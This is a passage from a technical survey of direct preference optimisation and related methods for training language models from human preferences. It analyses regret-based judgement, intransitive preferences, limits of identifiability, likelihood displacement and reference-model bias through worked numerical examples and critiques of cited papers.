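With three turns and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

This loss gives early turns more weight, which may be useful in practice. Shi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. But the weights do not remove the effect of luck. In the server example, the only decision has a weight of 1, so DMPO would learn the same 66% as DPO. For longer trajectories with deterministic replies, the unequal weights also stop the soft values from cancelling, so the loss no longer recovers $\pi^*$ exactly. Shi and colleagues concede that in general "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic multi-turn environments, and present DMPO as a good approximation.

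Methods that observe numerical rewards can also average over replies. *RTPO* (2026) saves the state of the environment before a turn, starts several attempts from it, and compares each attempt with the others. Luck from earlier turns is the same for every attempt, so it cancels. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the error that arises without such a shared start. If the value of the original prompt is the baseline for a later turn, the estimated advantage of that turn also includes the earlier rewards and the change in value since the prompt. DPO could also use pairs that branch from a shared state, but this would remove only the luck before the branch, and in the server example all the luck comes after it.

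### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

Knox and colleagues question whether people compare behaviour by adding up rewards. On the grid, moving two steps loses two points whether the steps go towards the goal or away from it, so a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between them. Most people would prefer the steps towards the goal. The same judge would also prefer a car speeding at a wall, which has not yet lost any reward, to one that has lost some by escaping a crash with a scrape.

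Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a fragment fall short of optimal ones. Regret is the negated sum of the optimal advantages. When transitions are deterministic, the advantages telescope, and for a fragment from $s_i$ to $s_j$ this gives

$$-\text{regret}=\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_j)-V(s_i).$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary optimal value, without a KL penalty. For two complete responses to one prompt, $V(s_j)$ is zero and $V(s_i)$ cancels, so judging by regret and judging by total reward give the same choice probabilities. Ordinary DPO data therefore cannot show whether people judge by regret or by total reward. Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for their method TDPO, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual way of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption.

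The difference matters for fragments and for uncertain replies. If regret is computed with soft values instead of ordinary ones, its negative is exactly the sum of the log-ratios, $\sum_t\ell_t$. People who judge by this regret compare the same quantity that the DPO loss contains, with no boundary values or luck left over. In the server example, they would prefer the immediate restart only 21% of the time, even when it happened to work, and DPO with the reply left out would learn the optimal 21%.

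*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on this result. Its method, CPL, scores a fragment by the discounted sum of its log-probabilities and trains the policy to give preferred fragments the higher score. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a reference policy, which replaces the log-probabilities with log-ratios. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people judge by regret with logistic noise. They derive DPO as the special case in which the fragments start from the same state and each consists of a single action, the whole response.

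Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using fragments of 64 steps. With one label per fragment pair, it outperformed earlier methods on five of the six. The labels came from a trained agent's estimate of regret, so this test shows that CPL works when its assumption holds but does not test whether people satisfy it. On four sets of human judgements about simulated walking and hopping robots, the results were mixed. On one set, CPL scored 109 against 89 for a method that first learns a reward, but on another it scored 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labelled the second of these sets followed fixed rules.

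When Knox and colleagues had crowdworkers compare fragments of a delivery task on a grid, regret predicted the workers' choices better than reward did. The task had no random transitions, so the experiment shows little about how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. Judging decisions also takes expertise, because one has to recognise a good choice that turned out badly. Many agents, moreover, learn from automatic checks of the outcome.

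Applying the soft version to fragments is also a problem because soft advantages depend on $\beta$ and on the reference model, and people who compare two reasoning steps have no reason to consider either. This does not matter for complete responses to the same prompt, since the soft values cancel.

Confusing the two kinds of judgement does more damage in one direction than the other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but developers treat the fitted advantage as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The opposite mistake is worse, because if people judge fragments by reward and training assumes regret, the policy can be wrong even with unlimited data, as when people saw no difference between the opening tokens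 a and b.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Even when people compare complete responses, DPO requires their choices to follow the logistic function. If the choices follow $\sigma(\Delta r/\tau)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise, DPO still learns an optimal policy, but for a penalty weight of $\beta\tau$ instead of $\beta$. Careless judges have a larger $\tau$, which keeps the learned policy closer to the reference policy.

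Another form of noise, in which people sometimes choose at random, does more damage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, but people choose at random 10% of the time. The log-odds are then 1.68 for A over B and 1.68 for B over C, which add up to 3.36, but the log-odds for A over C are only 2.65, so no reward fits all three comparisons.

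In the extreme case, the population's pooled preferences are intransitive. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around this circle add up to $3\ln2$, but under any reward they must add up to zero. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. DPO then keeps the three responses in the reference model's proportions, although everyone has clear preferences.

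Pooling people with different tastes can mislead even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 70% of users find a brief answer better than a detailed one by 1 point, while 30% find it worse by 4 points. The detailed answer has the higher average reward, by 0.5, yet the brief one wins 52% of comparisons. This is the same problem as in the server example, with the choice of judge in place of the server's reply. If the prompt indicates what kind of answer the user wants, the model can learn a separate reward for each group, and the problem disappears. Otherwise the token log-ratios reflect the tastes of an average judge, which may not match those of any actual user.

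*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses no reward and instead defines a Q-function from preferences between entire conversations, in an environment that may be random. This can accommodate cycles, but it changes what the policy optimises. An immediate restart wins 66% of comparisons with the backup, so a policy that maximises its chance of being preferred would restart immediately, even though restarting has a much lower expected reward.

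## How well can preference data and a trained network recover the policy?

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO is guaranteed to recover the conditionally optimal policy only if the comparisons connect every possible response, each comparison has enough labels, and the network can represent the result. Real data and models fall well short of these conditions. At most prefixes, a DPO model's token log-ratios depend on how the network generalises from a small set of responses.

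### Which comparisons determine the policy?

With unlimited labels, comparing two responses determines the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy. If chains of comparisons link all possible responses to a prompt, as three comparisons did in the two-token example, these ratios determine the whole policy.

When people compare fewer of the possible pairs of responses, the data don't determine a single policy. Suppose they compare only aa and bb, and 6 in 7 prefer aa. The optimal policy has an 80% probability of opening with a, then a 75% probability of a after a and 50% after b, which makes aa six times as probable as bb. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 90% and 85% for the same three choices gives the same odds, so it has the same loss.

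The training algorithm determines which of the many equally good policies a model learns. If the model has a separate logit for each token at each prefix, small gradient steps from the reference model bring the probability of a to about 76% as the first token, 62% after a and 66% after b. Training raises all three probabilities because each increase makes aa more likely relative to bb. But people have no preference between ba and bb, so the rise from 50% to 66% after b is an error, and it makes the log-ratio of a at that prefix positive when it should be zero.

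Leaving a single response out of the comparisons can matter, because the probability of a next token is a sum over everything that could follow it. Suppose unlimited comparisons link aa, ba and bb, but ab never appears. The data fix the probabilities of aa, ba and bb in the ratio 6:1:1 but leave the probability of ab undetermined. The probability of opening with a could then be anywhere between 75% and 100%, and the probability that a second a follows the first could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

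No dataset can contain enough comparisons to link all the responses a language model could write. Most prompts in the data have only one or a few pairs of responses, and the model will also be given prompts that are not in the data. Where the comparisons don't determine a probability, it depends on the reference model and on how the network generalises.

### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor step scores of earlier log-ratio models to this gap, because training constrains only the total score for a finished response. That total can be divided among the steps in different ways that fit the labels, and some of these reward formatting or other features that merely accompany success.

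Their method, IPVRM, instead trains the average log-ratio of the tokens so far, $\bar v_t$, at every prefix. Averaging prevents long prefixes from getting extreme scores merely because they contain more tokens. If the solution reaches the right answer, the loss at each prefix is $-\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)$. If it reaches a wrong one, the loss is $-\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)\big)$. The margin $m$ pushes the two groups of scores apart. For the training data, the researchers sampled five solutions per problem, kept the problems with both right and wrong answers, and used one solution of each kind.

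Every prefix gets the label of the solution it came from, even if the mistake came after the prefix. If many solutions shared a prefix, their labels would average out to that prefix's chance of success. In practice a long prefix occurs only once, so the network has to average across similar prefixes.

The benefit depends on the model. On ProcessBench, IPVRM's lead of 11 points over DPO with Qwen3 0.6B shrank to about 6 points with two Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and to 3 points with Qwen3 8B (45.6 against 42.4). In choosing among complete solutions, the 8B models were practically equal. The largest model seems to have filled in more of what the labels left open, although one model is thin evidence for a trend. (The paper's introduction swaps two of the accuracies for choosing solutions quoted earlier. In the full results, DPO scores 26.3 and training on outcome labels 25.1,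 so DPO was the better of the two on both tests.)

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of early and late prefixes in the loss. For the 0.6B model, putting more weight on early prefixes improved mistake detection from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy in choosing solutions to MATH problems from 45.2 to 43.1. Putting more weight on late prefixes lowered mistake detection to 37.2 and raised accuracy in choosing solutions to 46.5. The same labels therefore support different divisions of credit, and which division is better depends on what it is used for.

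The evidence at the level of single tokens is much weaker. At random points in solutions, the researchers took the five most probable next tokens, had the model complete the solution once from each, and compared the outcome with the change in score that the token caused. The correlation across 2,500 completions was 0.02, about the size of the sampling error. But a perfect estimate might not have done much better. If single tokens typically change the chance of success by one percentage point, even their exact effects would correlate at only about 0.02 with a single right-or-wrong outcome. Testing the token scores properly would take many completions from each token.

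The 0.6B model averaged 16.3% on five maths benchmarks when reinforcement learning used IPVRM as an additional reward, compared with 14.5% with answer checking alone and 14.0% with log-ratios from DPO. IPVRM's scores can evidently help a policy without being accurate for individual tokens.

### When one response always wins

Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so one response in each pair wins every time in the data. If 6 in 7 people prefer aa to ba, even five labels for that pair would be unanimous 46% of the time. When a pair's labels are unanimous, its DPO loss has no minimum, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as the difference in implicit reward grows.

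Azar and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that if one response is always preferred to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. This holds for every $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ no longer keeps the model close to the reference model. They argue that this is less of a problem for RLHF in practice because its reward model does not fit the labels perfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model in the second step.

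Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(I_\theta(y_w)-I_\theta(y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2\Big].$$

The difference in implicit reward now has a finite target of one half, so the target difference in log-probability relative to the reference model is $1/(2\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ again keeps the policy closer to the reference.

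The drawback is that IPO estimates a different quantity. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response in a single pair, then with unlimited labels IPO's difference in implied reward is $p-\tfrac12$. For aa against ba this is 0.36, whereas the difference in Bradley-Terry reward is $\ln 6\approx1.79$. So even with unlimited data, IPO's log-ratios are not the soft advantages of the Bradley-Terry reward.

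With DPO, the log-ratios also stay finite if the network treats many pairs alike and their labels disagree, because the loss then has a minimum. If the network is large enough to memorise each pair separately, that minimum disappears. Developers then rely on stopping early, so the size of a log-ratio partly reflects how long they trained. The results of a method that compares log-ratios with a fixed threshold therefore also depend on training length.

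### What a limited network can represent

The derivation of DPO allows the policy to be any distribution over responses. But a network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing their values for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse what happens when a network cannot tell some responses apart. A reward model first computes features of a response and then a score from those features. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs with the same features. The loss in excess of what someone who knew $p$ could achieve is exactly

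$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the model's difference in reward. The first term is the *embedding loss*, the information lost when different responses have the same features. The second is the *agreement cost*, which remains when no reward can reproduce the averaged preferences, for example because they form a cycle.

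Richer features cannot raise a network's lowest achievable total loss, because the network can ignore the additional ones. Dong and colleagues argue that an intermediate number of features may be best, because richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing cycles that coarser features hide. In the earlier cycle, where two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison whether the features distinguish all three responses or merge A and C. It is all agreement cost in the first case and all embedding loss in the second.

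In their experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. By the argument above, any increase beyond that point must come from how they fitted the reward. Their results for DPO are weaker still, because they kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses with the same features, rather than training a policy for each set of features.

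DPO has to express a response's reward as a sum of per-token contributions. In the same paper, Dong and colleagues prove that this requirement adds no error under an assumption they call *prefix-covering*. It requires that the positions at which two responses share a prefix can be determined from their features, and that prefixes of different lengths never have the same features. Each token's contribution can then be the change it causes in a score for prefixes, as in reward shaping. The assumption concerns only which texts the network can distinguish, so it can hold even if the preference data lack most of those texts.

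Suppose the network in the two-token example cannot tell whether a response opened with a or b, so the probability that the second token is a must be the same in both cases. Comparisons of aa with ab imply a probability of 75%, and comparisons of ba with bb imply 50%. If the data contain equal numbers of both, DPO learns 62.5%. If nine in ten of these comparisons open with a, it learns 72.5%. The regularised objective has a single optimum for this network, about 71%, which is closer to 75% because the best policy usually opens with a. DPO's answer depends on the mix of pairs in the data, because DPO does not weight prefixes by how often its own policy produces them.

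Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, make this argument in general. Each setting of a network's parameters gives one implicit reward function, and together these functions form a small part of all possible reward functions. With unlimited labels, DPO finds the member of this set that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^\theta_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

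where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$, $p^*$ is the true probability of preferring $y$, and $p^\theta$ is the model's. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the rewards that the network can express. If the true reward is among them and the comparisons link the responses, the counts do not matter. Otherwise the network has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts set the terms.

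Their example has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$. It multiplies B's probability by $e^{\theta}$ and A's by $e^{-\theta}$, leaves C's unchanged, and then renormalises. Making B more likely than C therefore makes A less likely. The outcomes at $\beta=1$ are as follows.

| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
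| Reference model | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing only B with C | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally often | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, comparing only A with B | 51% | 2.20 |
| Best available policy for the regularised objective | 66% | 2.42 |

When nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO makes the best response the least likely one and lowers the average reward below that of the reference model. This can happen even when the data include a small number of the other two comparisons. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward, because the reward model scores every response the policy generates. The reference model in this example gives each response a probability of one third, so DPO can fail in this way even when the reference model covers every response well.

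Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express. Unrestricted, these corrections could account for the whole reward, so AuxDPO allows only those that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy chosen by RLHF. In the example, this requires the same correction for A and B. The true rewards (3, 2, 1) then split into corrections of (2.5, 2.5, 1) and an implicit reward of (0.5, −0.5, 0), whatever the counts. The resulting policy gives A a probability of 51% at $\beta=1$. This avoids the reversal but falls short of the optimal 66% because the approximation is accurate only for large $\beta$.

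AuxDPO outperformed DPO in tests with Llama 3.1 8B. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, the model correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO.

It is less clear that these gains come from correcting the projection. AuxDPO has two free numbers per comparison, while the condition on them has one equation per network parameter. With billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons, the only exact solution will usually be $\delta=0$, which gives ordinary DPO. In practice AuxDPO imposes the condition through a penalty, so the numbers can differ from zero, but the theory does not specify by how much. A network of this size can also fit nearly any set of labels on its training pairs,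 so the more pressing problem is what it learns about responses outside the data.

### Learning the wording instead of the meaning

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal state. They trained both on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead 52% of the time. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

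The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model generate new responses, labelled them with one of the two rewards, and applied DPO again. Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to judge responses through its implicit reward without learning to write good ones. This refutes the suggestion that implicit rewards perform poorly because the same model must do both. A model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while multiplying the reference model's total probability of a correct response by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model's probability was one in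 a billion and $\delta/\beta=5$, the trained model's can remain below two in ten million.

One experiment used a puzzle in which a correct response must visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary reward model's 98.0%, yet the same model never generated a correct route. Accuracy in ranking finished responses is therefore poor evidence that a DPO model will choose good tokens when generating a response.

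Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in a response. They analyse the case of one-token responses and a network whose internal representations stay fixed during training. An ordinary reward model learns a direction in representation space, so a new word with a similar representation gets a similar score. In a language model, each token has its own row of weights for computing its logit. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes only those two tokens' rows. The log-ratios of two unseen tokens, such as "sure" and "never", always remain equal, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance.

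Longer responses can make matters worse, because raising the probability of one token, such as "yes", lowers that of tokens with similar meanings that would have fitted in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on statements to agree or disagree with, using four agreeing responses as winners and four disagreeing ones as losers. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the ordinary reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, almost always ranking disagreement above agreement. Since an implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios, many of the log-ratios in the reworded responses must have been wrong too.

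This experiment used very few responses, which favours memorising them. With six models trained on UltraFeedback, the effect was milder but in the same direction. The ordinary reward models were generally more accurate on new examples and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. This limits the broader claim by Lin and colleagues that implicit rewards generalise worse to new kinds of data, since their datasets mostly contained chat and summaries. Implicit rewards have a clearer weakness with changes of wording, which matter for a token-level policy because a model that writes its own responses soon reaches prefixes worded differently from the training data.

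### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses in its training data, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 5, the loss improves as much as if the first had risen by 3 and the second had stayed the same.

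When training lowers the probability of the compared responses, shared parameters can shift that probability to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a model writes replies with zero, one or three apologies, each with probability one third. Its only parameter, $\theta$, multiplies the probability of a reply with $k$ apologies by $e^{\theta k}$, after which the probabilities are renormalised. If 73% of people prefer one apology to none, then at $\beta=1$ the loss is lowest at $\theta=1$. The preferred reply is then $e$ times as likely as the one with no apology, which matches the labels. But its probability has fallen from 33% to 11%, and 84% of the model's replies now contain three apologies.

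A fall in a preferred response's probability can be correct. In the two-token example, two thirds of people prefer ab to ba, yet the optimal policy lowers the probability of ab from 25% to 20% because aa is better than both. If every comparison pairs two random responses from the reference model, even the winners' average log-ratio is slightly negative under the optimal policy, at −0.07. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive method penalises any fall of a preferred response below its reference probability. This would prevent the harmful fall in the apology example, but it would also penalise the correct one here.

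Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that some decline is unavoidable on average. For any trained model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The average log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model, taken over responses drawn from the reference model, is the KL divergence with the sign reversed. Since the divergence is never negative, this average is at most zero, and it falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they apply DPO. If this makes the preferred responses typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-ratio must also fall below zero. The same identity holds for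 the next token at any single prefix.

The identity does not determine what happens to any particular response. Suppose a reference model has 100 equally likely responses, and training divides the probability of one of them by $e^{50}$. At $\beta=1$ the average log-ratio is −0.49, although each of the other 99 responses has become slightly more likely. The average can therefore be negative even when nearly every response, including nearly every preferred one, has become more likely. To tell whether a fall in a particular response's probability is an error, one would have to know its optimal probability, which depends on the rewards of all the other responses.

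## Is the optimal policy itself what people prefer?

Even if a DPO model equals the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the regularised objective, it may not mostly write the responses people prefer, because $\pi^*$ depends on the reference model as well as on the reward. If the reference model strongly favours a worse response, $\pi^*$ can favour it too.

### A worse response can stay more likely

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, w and l, and people prefer w 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of w is then higher by $\ln 9\approx2.20$. The reference model writes w with probability 0.05 and l with probability 0.95. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of w by 9, from 1/19 to 9/19, so

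$$\pi^*(w)=\frac{9}{9+19}\approx0.32.$$

A model that matches $\pi^*$ perfectly therefore writes the worse response about two times in three. People would still prefer its responses to the reference model's about 61% of the time, counting identical responses as half a win.

For any policy $\pi$, write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(w\mid x)-\log\pi(l\mid x)$, and write $\Delta r$ for the reward of w minus that of l. The formula for the optimal policy gives

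$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) points out that $\pi^*$ gives the lower-reward response the higher probability whenever $\delta_{\text{ref}} < -\Delta r/\beta$, and calls this a bias inherited from the reference model. The formula for $\pi^*$ uses the exact reward, so this bias is not reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in a learned reward.

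The log-ratios of complete responses do not have this bias. In the example, the log-ratios are 1.86 for w and −0.34 for l, which gives the true difference of 2.20. The same model can therefore rank w above l by log-ratio and still generate l more often. At a single prefix, the token log-ratios also rank tokens by $Q^*$, while the token probabilities depend on both $Q^*$ and the reference model's probabilities. Berdoz and colleagues base a decoding method on this difference. However, the log-ratios of early tokens still depend on the reference model through the soft values.

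### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same inequality. They argue that DPO rests on a hidden assumption that $\pi^*$ gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

$$\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

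for every pair in the data. If a pair violates the condition, they claim, DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives. RLHF converges to $\pi^*$, while DPO only improves on the reference model and can get stuck in an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies with $\delta_{\text{ref}}<\delta_\pi<0$. Such a policy has raised the odds of w but still writes l more often.

The point about the reference model is correct, and the example violates the condition, since $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −2.94 and $-\Delta r/\beta$ is −2.20. But the two methods remain equivalent there. The derivation of DPO replaces $\Delta r$ with $\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\text{ref}})$, which is an identity whether $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive or negative. With unlimited labels in the true proportions, and with $u=\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\delta_\theta$ belongs to the model in training,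 the DPO loss is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(u)-0.1\log\sigma(-u).$$

The loss is smallest at $\sigma(u)=0.9$, or $u=\ln9$, which again gives w a probability of 0.32. The RLHF optimum is therefore in the "undesirable" set, and a DPO model that ends up there may have correctly optimised the regularised objective.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already proved the general result. If a share $p$ of people prefer w, the labels reflect that share and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then DPO and RLHF have the same optimum:

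$$\frac{\pi^*(w\mid x)}{\pi^*(l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Their theorem has no condition on which response ends up more likely.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that the substitution holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, but say that the assumption matters for the equivalence of the objectives. They argue that the DPO loss always falls as $\delta_\theta$ rises, so its optimum is infinite, whereas the RLHF optimum is finite and can be negative. This is true if w wins every comparison in the data, but with such labels DPO also departs from RLHF when the assumption holds. For example, if the reference model gave each response a probability of one half, $\pi^*$ would give w a probability of 0.9, and training on these labels would still move the trained policy's probability of w towards 1.

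The proof of their theorem uses different labels for its two directions. The argument that the methods agree when the condition holds uses the true preference probabilities, for which $\pi^*$ minimises the loss. The argument that they disagree otherwise counts w as the winner every time, so a further rise in $\delta_\theta$ lowers the loss. In the example, moving w from 0.32 to 0.5 lowers that one-sided loss from 0.105 to 0.051 but raises the loss under the true proportions from 0.325 to 0.346. With the same kind of labels in both directions, the condition does not affect whether the methods agree. A later proof in the same appendix, about the paper's own method, even takes DPO's optimum to be $\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, which is the RLHF optimum.

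### What one-sided labels change

Yang and colleagues' concern applies more strongly to real datasets with one label per pair. A network that fits each pair separately treats one person's choice as evidence that everyone agrees, so its log-ratios grow without limit. Chen and colleagues warn against this inference.

Nine times out of ten, the single label in the example favours w. Training then raises the probability of w past 0.32 and eventually past one half, which moves the model away from the optimum of the regularised objective and towards the majority preference. One time in ten, the label favours l, and the probability of w falls towards zero. With ten labels, the most likely split is nine to one, which gives the correct 0.32, but a split of eight to two gives 0.17.

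Yang and colleagues also argue that training can stall before w overtakes l. The weight of a pair in the gradient is $\sigma(-u)$, which falls as $\delta_\theta$ rises. In the example it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 when w reaches one half, which slows training without stopping it. The slowdown can be severe for long responses. In their data, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 47, and a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-47$ at $\beta=0.1$ would have a weight of only 0.009 by the time the two responses were equally likely. A training run of ordinary length might never get that far, and Chen and colleagues find that DPO rarely reverses the order of two responses in practice. The loss can fall even when the order has not reversed, so developers have to check the probabilities directly to know whether the preferred responses have become more likely than the rejected ones.

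### Adding a margin

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), starts by adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_\pi]$ to the regularised objective, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour the winners in the data. This leads to a DPO loss with a margin $m$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}})-m\big)\big],\qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid x)}\right).$$

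When the labels occur in their true proportions, the minimum moves from $\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$ to $\delta_{\text{ref}}+(\Delta r+m)/\beta$. A large enough $\gamma$ therefore makes every winner more likely than the response it beat. In the example, any $\gamma$ above 0.036 does this. At $\gamma=0.25$, the value in the paper's main experiments, w would have a probability of 0.99.

The margin does not depend on how many people prefer w. If only 51% did, CPO with the same $\gamma$ would still give w a probability of 0.91. CPO therefore favours the response most people prefer, but it can greatly exaggerate a weak preference.

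The guarantee also applies only to this loss, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The exact optimum of their constrained objective uses $\pi^*$ in the margin, where the loss uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At that optimum, w is only about 0.36 when $\gamma=0.036$, and $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.19 for w to reach one half.

For responses of realistic length, the formula for the margin gives enormous values. If the reference model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{30}$. Every pair would then have almost full weight in the gradient, and changing $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20 would make no difference. In the experiments, that change raised the win rate from 21% to 27%, so the margins were presumably much smaller. The paper also describes a simplified version with one constant margin.

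In the main comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on a version of UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, with those on the first adjusted for response length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| CPO | 26.6 | 32.6 |

On Arena-Hard the 90% confidence intervals of CPO and DPO just fail to overlap. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is small.

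In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining comparisons. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that CPO works better than DPO when the reference model is poor. The paper doesn't report a DPO score from an unspoiled model with the same judge, so we can't tell how much the spoiling lowered DPO's win rate.

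Another of their tests counts against their explanation for CPO's advantage. They trained a version of DPO that sets $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero whenever it is negative. With labels in the true proportions, this version also makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one, so it removes the violation as fully as CPO does. Its length-adjusted win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. Most of CPO's advantage must therefore come from something else about the margin, such as its size or how it varies between pairs.

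### How often does the optimum favour the worse response?

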